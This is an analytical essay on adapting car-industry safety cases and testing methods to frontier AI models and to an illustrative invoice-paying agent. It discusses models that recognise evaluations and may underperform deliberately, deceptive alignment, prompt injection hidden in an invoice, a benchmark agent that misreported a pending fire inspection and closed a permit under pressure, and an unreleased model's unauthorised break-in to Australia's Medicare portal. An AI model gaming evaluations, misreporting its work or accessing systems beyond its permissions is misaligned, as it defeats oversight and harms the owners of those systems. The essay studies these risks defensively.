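Even deciding whether a company has crossed a threshold can be difficult. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.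 Both statements can be true, because the first concerns the company's overall progress and the second concerns a single model. Declaring a threshold met in advance leaves more time to prepare, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the danger.

### Arguing that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed that frontier developers write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea further. Unlike a safety framework, which applies to a whole company, a safety case concerns one system in one setting. The safety case must also justify the framework by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release.

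The simplest version is an *inability argument*, which holds that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Applied to cyberattacks, with some details invented, it has five steps:

1. The developer sets an objective. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below 1 in 10 million.
2. Experts list the ways in which the model could cause such an event, for example by shutting down the computers of many hospitals at once.
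3. For each, they choose a "red line", an ability without which the attack would fail. Here it might be breaking into a well-defended network without expert help.
4. Testers try to get the model to do this, using the tools and prompts that a real attacker would use.
5. The developer allows for later improvement. The sketch includes a buffer for a year of gains from better prompting and tools, and for some further training. Once the model has used up the buffer, the developer needs a new safety case.

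The test results can be weaker evidence than they seem. If a model fails all of 60 independent attempts, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper limit of 5% on its success rate. At a 5% success rate, an attacker who can try 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. To show that 100 attempts have less than a 5% chance of any success, the testers would need about 5,800 failures in a row. They would need far fewer if the network locked out intruders after a few attempts, so the argument should also account for the network's defences.

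The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models increasingly recognise evaluations. A model that deliberately did badly on one would appear to lack an ability it has. The EU Code requires developers to use methods that reduce this risk, which does not arise when testing a pedestrian detector.

The largest gap lies between the red line and the objective. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10 million a year from experience alone would take 30 million years without such an event, so the argument depends on the experts' judgement that no model below the red line could cause one. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in a published template for a cyber inability argument, which uses test evidence to support the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" without explaining why a system that fails the tests poses no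 risk. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their own sketch would be enough for a real system.

Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. In 2025, several developers said they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution. Developers of such models must instead argue that the safeguards work or that the model will not use its dangerous abilities. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

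### Does the argument come too late?

Feakins and colleagues think that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Clymer's and Buhl's groups justify safety cases for frontier AI by pointing to their use in nuclear power, aviation and other industries. That justification fails if frontier developers do not adopt the practices that made safety cases useful in those industries.

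Their main complaint is that developers train a model first and argue for its safety afterwards. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because they don't crash in tests. Engineers test how bird strikes affect an engine, but the result is one part of a much longer safety argument. A frontier developer that worked this way would begin its safety case before training and record, for example, why it removed certain biology papers from the training data.

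Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard analysis thin. Clymer's group considers catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level, and who decides. In ISO 21448's terms, starting from a list of catastrophes is like starting from collisions without asking which vehicle behaviours could lead to them. Smaller failures with the same cause could provide an early warning, but a developer that leaves them out of the analysis has less reason to record them.

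The paper's alternative argument covers two hazards, help with weapons of mass destruction and *deceptive alignment*, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each, it requires evidence from development, deployment and use after release. In the weapons example, the developer examines the training data, trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds further safeguards and then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This order of work is better, but the example doesn't estimate how much each measure reduces the risk, so it doesn't help the developer decide whether to accept what remains.

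The criticism is fair for much of the early research, but less so for Buhl and colleagues, who used deployment only as their main example and noted that some industries start safety cases before development and update them throughout a system's life. Practice has also changed. The EU Code requires lighter assessments at set points during development and a full one before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes claims about the processes that produced the company's models and about their internal use. It presents its argument on misalignment as eight numbered claims, followed by limitations and an overall risk assessment.

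One of those claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims rest on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training processes used, and an assessment of the models themselves. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" if they have different weaknesses, like the sensors in BMW's example. But if models can recognise tests, both the experience with earlier models and the assessment of the new ones could be misleading. Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognise evaluations without this being detected among the report's limitations.

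Another of the eight claims is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. This claim, which requires the developer to argue that it has not overlooked an important hazard, is the hardest to support. Under ISO 21448, representative driving gives some evidence about hazards that nobody listed, but a list of threats gives no evidence about what it omits.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to the safety case format rather than the timing. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His concern is close to Leveson's older criticism that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. An AI company also has a strong commercial reason to conclude that its model is safe.

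Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case *is* a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt's objection applies to "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. This answers only part of the objection, because a team that starts its safety case early still has a conclusion to defend, and may have been defending it for years by the time of release.

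Buhl and colleagues reply more convincingly that evidence does not determine a decision by itself. A company that collects 500 test results and releases the model has concluded that the results are good enough, whether or not it writes down why. An explicit argument lets a reviewer find the weak step, such as the jump from 60 failed attacks to "no risk". This reply works only if the reviewer is independent and can see the evidence both for and against the claim.

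The *International AI Safety Report* suggests having outside experts write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases. That is a reason to choose a different name, but paying outside experts to find the strongest case against release would still reduce the bias that worries Greenblatt. A developer can also ask its staff to estimate the risk instead of arguing that it is acceptable, and leave the decision to someone else, so that a high estimate counts as a useful result rather than a failed safety case.

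## Which of these practices fit a general-purpose model?

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, to handle its invoices. The agent can open incoming invoices, look up purchase orders and suppliers' bank details, and send payments of up to €10,000. It handles 500 invoices every working day. The example is invented, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists document and claims processing among the tasks that suit a tightly restricted agent.

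The company mainly wants to prevent unauthorised payments, meaning payments that its rules do not allow. These can happen for three reasons:

- The agent makes an error, such as reading €950 as €9,500.
- Someone misuses it deliberately, for example by hiding an instruction to the agent in the small print of an invoice.
- The agent follows the rules when it recognises a test and breaks them at other times.

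ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, was designed to address errors. It excludes attacks and deliberate abuse, and its methods depend on a system behaving the same way on a test track as on the road. A practice borrowed from it may therefore work well against errors but give no protection against attacks or abuse, or against a model that behaves differently in testing than in use.

### A bounded operating domain

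A carmaker can restrict a car to motorways in daylight because it can describe the conditions that matter for safety, and the car can usually detect when they no longer hold. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot describe such conditions, and the model cannot reliably detect them. The developer can forbid burglary in its terms of use, but a burglar and a locksmith's apprentice can ask how to open a lock in exactly the same words, so the request does not reliably show whether the answer will cause harm or whether the user is breaking those terms.

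The company with the invoice agent is in a better position because it has given the model one job. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the operational design domain from vehicles to AI in general, and criticises most assessments of algorithms for ignoring the conditions of use. The domain would need new categories, such as who the users are, because road types and weather don't apply. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) suggests some for business software. Its "operational envelope" includes the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the properties that must hold in every run, and the regulations that limit its decisions.

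For the invoice agent, the envelope might cover approved suppliers, invoices in English or German, and payments in euros. The company also has to decide what happens when an invoice falls outside it. Under the scheme in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), leaving the envelope cancels all guarantees that depend on it and sends the system to a state of minimal risk. The agent would therefore hold an invoice in Polish and pass it to a clerk.

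How well these limits hold depends on how they are enforced. The agent cannot make a payment above €10,000 if the payment software rejects it, but if the limit appears only in the agent's written instructions, the agent may misread them or be fooled by an invoice written to trick it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that enforced limits also make the agent less useful for other work. An operating domain therefore suits a product built on a general-purpose model much better than it suits the model itself.

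### Triggering conditions

Engineers can use physics to look for triggering conditions in a car, such as low sun that can blind a camera or a metal sign that reflects radar. In a language model, the triggering condition may be a turn of phrase, the order of two documents or something a user wrote an hour earlier, and no comparable theory predicts which of these will cause an error.

The first half of system-theoretic process analysis carries over almost unchanged, because it concerns commands rather than causes. For "send payment", it identifies four failures: paying the wrong amount, paying before the goods arrive, paying late and incurring a fee, and not paying the supplier at all. Asking what happens if the agent gives the command twice adds duplicate payment to the list.

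The company has to experiment to find the conditions that cause these. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that resembles invoice processing. An agent had to prepare the next status update for a building permit. A summary stated that the building had passed every inspection, but the source records showed that a fire-safety reinspection was still pending. The agent looked up the records, but after the simulated user told it not to turn this into a full review, it reported that it had found no obstacle. When the user pressed again, the agent closed the permit.

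The triggering condition here seems to be a misleading summary combined with a user in a hurry. The company can test this combination with an invoice marked "final notice" whose bank details differ from the register. It can't know how many other combinations would cause a failure, so for a language model this analysis produces a list of known weaknesses but little confidence that the list is complete.

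### Scenario coverage

Coverage measures assume that one test can represent a group of similar situations. That assumption was already doubtful in Koopman's example of pedestrians in yellow and grey coats. Developers of a general-purpose model also lack a finite list of factors for forming the groups.

They can organise tests by type of failure instead. Jia and colleagues chose 16 types, including acting beyond one's authority and drifting away from the original goal. For each type, experts wrote seven scenarios and a language model expanded these into 60 more, making 1,072 in total. Twelve agents went through every scenario twice, once told in the prompt that they were trusted to work independently and once warned about their limits. On average, automated judges rated 47.1% of the runs unsafe, and the warning reduced the rate for most types of risk.

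The scenarios are useful for comparing agents and finding weak spots, but that figure does not estimate how often agents misbehave at work. A simulated user put pressure on the agent in every scenario, all 16 types had equal weight regardless of how common they are, and none of the 12 models is among today's leading ones. The scenarios cover all 16 types because they were written to do so, so that coverage is not evidence about any type outside the 16.

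The company can test the invoice agent with a method closer to the car industry's. It can list factors such as language, file type, whether the supplier is new, and whether the purchase order matches, and then cover every pair of values with tests. But passing one test is weak evidence that the agent will correctly handle similar invoices, or even the same invoice on another day.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, in which a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each.

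| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

A company that compared only the single-try scores would see a gap of less than seven percentage points between the first and last of these models and miss the 29-point gap on the stricter measure.

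The errors also vary in how consistently they recur. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly at random, it would get all 16 answers right in about 70% of families. It did so in 92.4%, because it got a few questions wrong almost every time. Such a question acts much like a triggering condition, and engineers can study it once they find it. Across all 18 models, though, only about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly. The rest came from questions it answered correctly only on some tries, so a single test could easily have missed the problem.

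Kelly and colleagues selected questions that some model had already got wrong, and the models had no tools, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary work. Most of the wrong answers involved images. The invoice company can reuse the strict scoring rule by running every scenario several times, with small changes, and counting it as passed only if every run succeeds. In about 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, and one wrong digit on an invoice can send money to the wrong account.

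### An acceptance criterion and 30,000 clean tasks

Developers set a car's acceptance criterion in injuries per hour or per mile. A general-purpose model has no such common unit, because a count of bad answers would treat a flawed poem the same as a wrong drug dose. Once the model has a single job, the company can choose a unit and might, for example, accept at most one unauthorised payment in 10,000 tasks.

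By the 3/n rule, if the agent completes about 30,000 independent, representative tasks without an unauthorised payment, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is no more than one in 10,000. The agent handles that many tasks in 60 working days. The company should also work out how many unauthorised payments the criterion allows. At 125,000 tasks a year, a rate of one in 10,000 is about 12 a year, which may be more than its auditors would tolerate.

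The company's task is easier than a carmaker's in one respect. It can replay 30,000 old invoices in a night or two through copies of the agent connected to a simulated bank, while a robotaxi company cannot replay 275 million miles of driving on real streets. But the result depends on the invoices being independent and representative, and on the agent staying the same.

Independence fails if the company builds its tests from a smaller stock of invoices. Suppose the 30,000 tasks are 30 variations on each of 1,000 invoices. A standard correction from survey statistics gives the number of independent tasks they are worth:

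n(effective) = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here m is the number of variations per invoice and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (none) to 1 (all variations fail together). Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 within families for the 12 best models. With ρ = 0.1, the 30,000 tasks count as about 7,700 independent ones, and the limit they support weakens from one in 10,000 to about one in 2,600. With ρ = 0.2, the limit is about one in 1,500. These values are rough because the correction was designed for averages rather than rare events, and errors on invoices may be correlated differently from errors on exam questions.

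New users make the tests less representative. If the company buys a subsidiary whose invoices make up 5% of the work, and the agent makes an unauthorised payment on one in 500 of them, those payments alone reach the overall limit of one in 10,000.

A model update weakens old evidence, as it does for robotaxis, but the company may not control when the update happens. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their benchmark, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and routed requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Neighbouring versions can differ widely. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 49.7% of the question families on the strict measure, compared with 73.7% for version 5.2. Even after an improvement like that, the company would need to rerun its tests to know whether the new version handles its own invoices better. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* accordingly ties each certificate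 to one version of an agent.

Even when these conditions are carefully met, the method doesn't work for rare catastrophes. Suppose the company could survive a certain kind of fraud only if it happened less than once in 100 million tasks. To show that the rate was this low, the company would need 300 million tasks without such fraud, which is 2,400 years of work, or 300 million realistic invoices to replay. The developer of a popular model might see that many tasks in days, but few of them would give the model an opportunity to do serious harm, and the developer would be testing for a catastrophe by waiting to see whether one happened.

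### When the model behaves differently in tests

All these calculations assume that test results will hold in use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, calls this a "silent assumption" of safety benchmarks. The assumption fails if a model can recognise a test and behaves differently when it does.

Researchers have good evidence that models can recognise tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of the three large American developers did better than its predecessors. These results do not show how often models consider the question unprompted, or whether they act on the answer.

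Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises some experiments in which changing a model's awareness of being tested also changed its safety-relevant behaviour, by different amounts and in different directions. Other experiments found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue a judgement on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

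A small effect on average is little comfort to the invoice company, because it does not know whether its own agent is an exception. Suppose the agent recognises a share q of the test tasks and never makes an unauthorised payment in those. The clean record then supports only this limit:

rate in use ≤ (3/n) / (1 − q)

If q is 90%, then 30,000 clean tasks support a claim of at most one unauthorised payment in 1,000 tasks, instead of one in 10,000. If q is 100%, they support no limit on the rate at all. The company cannot measure q directly, and running more tests does not reduce q. The bias can also go the other way. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a test because it has detected that its actions have no real consequences.

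The company can avoid much of the problem by gathering its evidence from real work. For 60 days, the agent prepares real payments, a clerk checks each one before the money leaves, and the company counts the rejections. Because the tasks are real, they contain no artificial cues for the agent to recognise. This works only if the agent cannot tell when the checking stops, so its tools should return the same messages before and after. The clerk also has to stay attentive through thousands of correct payments, which people find hard.

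A frontier developer has no equivalent of a supervised field trial for the most dangerous abilities. For example, it cannot let a model attempt real cyberattacks to see whether the model behaves as it did in the laboratory.

### A simpler fallback

The warehouse scanner and the drone's monitor work because engineers can express the danger as a limit, and the machine has a safe state and enough time to reach it. A general-purpose model usually meets none of these conditions. Engineers can't write a simple rule to detect wrong legal advice, for example, and a user may act on the advice as soon as it appears.

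An invoice agent can meet all of them. Conventional software can sit between the agent and the bank and release a payment only if it passes three checks:

1. The supplier is on the approved register.
2. The account number matches the register.
3. The amount does not exceed what remains on the purchase order.

Any payment that fails a check goes to a clerk, and a needless stop usually causes a late fee at worst. A €9,500 payment on a €950 order fails the third check. If an instruction hidden in an invoice leads the agent to pay a different account, the payment fails the second. The same checks apply to every payment, even if the agent behaves well only in tests. The software therefore gives some protection against error, misuse and a change in behaviour, and nobody has to estimate how likely each is.

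A real supplier can still send an invoice for goods it never delivered, and the payment will pass all three checks. The agent must also be unable to edit the bank details in the register, or a fraudster could simply get it to change them first. A monitor has the same weakness when it shares a faulty position signal with the controller it watches.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) proposes explicit rules of this kind for agents that work in one domain, and distinguishes these agents from general-purpose ones, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet. A rule can stop a general-purpose agent from deleting a folder, but it can't be used to determine whether a line of code the agent has just written will create a security hole.

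A developer might use a second model to check the first, ideally one from another company. Results from *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that this would help less than it would if the two models failed independently. In one family of four versions of a question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three versions produced 11 failures in total. Across families where at least three models failed, the hardest version drew 61% of the failures on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random version. Models from different companies evidently share some weaknesses, so a developer has to measure how often two models fail together before relying on the second as a check.

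### Monitoring, and the Medicare portal

A robotaxi company owns its cars, can see what each one did and what happened next, and can restrict them all within hours. With a general-purpose model, this information is divided between the developer and the company that uses the model. The developer may see the conversation but not its consequences, which are visible to the company using the model, though that company can't see what happened inside the model. If people download the model and run it on their own computers, the developer sees neither the conversations nor the consequences.

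The invoice company can still count the payments that fail each check, corrections by clerks and complaints from suppliers, and divide each count by the number of tasks to get a rate. Blocked payments are near misses, so if the number blocked for mismatched account details doubles in a week, the company has a warning before it loses money, whether the cause is a model update or a new fraud.

In the car standards, field monitoring starts when the product is in use. That is too late for an AI agent, which can act on outside systems before it is released. In June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that the unauthorised access happened during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI told the Australian government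 that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records or other personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and messages the government released to parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 12 August | 54 |
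| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff notice the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |

Two long delays make up most of this time, and they need different remedies. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past runs. Only closer monitoring during training and testing could have shortened this delay. A reporting deadline would not have, because such deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident. OpenAI then waited at least 29 more days before telling anyone in Australia. If a rule like the EU Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches had applied, it would have cut this second delay to five days.

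The way OpenAI reported the breach also caused delays. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, and nine days passed before it reached the prime minister's office. *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found the timeliness and method of disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures were not designed to identify incidents of this kind. Agreeing in advance on whom to contact would help developers and governments.

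*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI now says it will notify affected parties immediately, is reviewing agent tests back to November 2025, and supports mandatory reporting. A company that waits until it fully understands an incident leaves others exposed to the same weakness. Here, the portal stayed vulnerable throughout, and anyone else could have found the same way in.

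PM&C recommends that Australia consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. The government plans to require reports of AI breaches and create a regulator, according to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026). Including misaligned behaviour matters because it could bring in near misses where an agent tried to break in and failed, which a regulator can learn from without the harm of a successful break-in.

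### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

A radar supplier can state a sensor's range and the conditions under which that range holds, and the carmaker then keeps the car within those limits. With a general-purpose model, this division of responsibility is much less clear. Feakins and colleagues separate "upstream" problems, which arise in the model itself, from "downstream" ones, which arise where a company uses it. That company, often called the deployer, has to answer for both, even if it cannot inspect the model.

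A workable rule is to give each duty to whoever has the information and the power to act on it. For the invoice agent, that might produce this division:

| Practice | Model developer | Company using the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | States which kinds of use it has tested | Sets the tools, permissions and payment limits |
| Triggering conditions | Publishes known weaknesses, such as giving in to pressure | Looks for conditions in its own invoices |
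| Scenario coverage | Reports results over repeated tries and small variations | Tests its own mix of languages, suppliers and file types |
| Acceptance criterion | Gives notice of updates and keeps the old version available for a time | Sets the limit and reruns its tests before switching |
| Fallback | Builds in refusals and filters against misuse | Runs the payment checks and employs the clerk |
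| Monitoring | Pools reports and warns all customers of shared faults | Reports unauthorised payments and near misses |

Only the developer can pool reports from all the companies using its model. If 1,000 small companies each run 300 tasks a month, each would need more than eight years to reach 30,000 tasks, but together they run 300,000 a month. A model fault that appears once in 50,000 tasks would occur about six times a month across the group, so the developer would see a pattern in what each company would take for bad luck. The pooled figure is less informative about any one company, because each has its own suppliers and permissions.

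Developers cannot pass some duties on to deployers. A deployer cannot find out whether a model recognises when it is being tested, or whether it could help someone design a weapon, so nobody will investigate these questions unless the developer does. Other risks depend on how the model is used, and a developer cannot know, for example, that a customer lets an agent edit the customer's register of bank accounts. Contracts can settle who does what, but a small company has little power to negotiate with a frontier developer, so regulators may have to require developers to provide at least the notice of updates and the list of known weaknesses. The developer of a downloadable model can publish its tests but cannot update or withdraw copies that others have downloaded, so more of the work falls to the deployer.

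### Safety without a failure rate

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) argues that the usual calculation of risk, frequency times consequences, is impractical for systems built on language models because nobody can list all the events or estimate their frequencies. It is least practical against an intelligent adversary. A fraudster chooses an attack based on the company's defences, so attack frequencies measured last year may not hold once those defences change.

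They recommend methods from other fields that do not need a rate. For example, engineers build lifts to carry far more than the permitted load, so they do not need to predict every way people will overload them. Other methods include using several different layers of defence, leaving gaps that keep a failure from spreading, designing systems to fail into a safe state, and calculating the worst possible outcome.

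The invoice company can use the last of these. Suppose its payment software limits the agent to €20,000 a day in total for accounts less than 30 days old, and an accountant reviews those payments every five working days. Fraud through a new account can then cost at most €100,000 before the accountant has a chance to notice it. This limit holds whether the cause is an error, a deceptive invoice or an agent that behaves differently outside tests. It depends on the accountant and on the payment software, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. A fraudster could still register an account and wait 31 days, so the company also needs a limit on payments to older accounts.

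The weakness of such methods is that they don't show a company when to stop. It can always add another layer, but without a rate it cannot tell how much the layer helps. The evidence for these methods is also thin. Gutfraind and Bier cite a study that reviewed more than 100 strategies for one language-model system and rated 15% as highly promising and new to the project, but this rating judged the ideas and did not measure whether they reduced errors. Gutfraind and Bier accept that probabilities become the better guide once enough data exist. The company will have enough data on common invoice errors within months, but it may never have enough on catastrophes and attacks. Where those data are missing, a limit on the possible loss is more useful than an invented probability.

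A bound is much harder to find for a general-purpose agent with internet access, because its possible actions have no obvious limit. A developer can create one by restricting what the agent can reach. OpenAI could have prevented the Medicare breach by giving its agent a stored copy of the web instead of a live connection, without having to estimate how likely the agent was to break into a government portal. A list of permitted websites would have been less protective, because a list for research on medical spending might well have included the portal.

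When a model is tested in isolation on a stored copy of the web, differences from the real web may make the test easier for the model to recognise and the result less informative about how it behaves in use. A carmaker testing on a closed track does not face this problem. A developer could therefore start a new model in isolation and connect it to live systems in small steps, limiting what it can change at each step.
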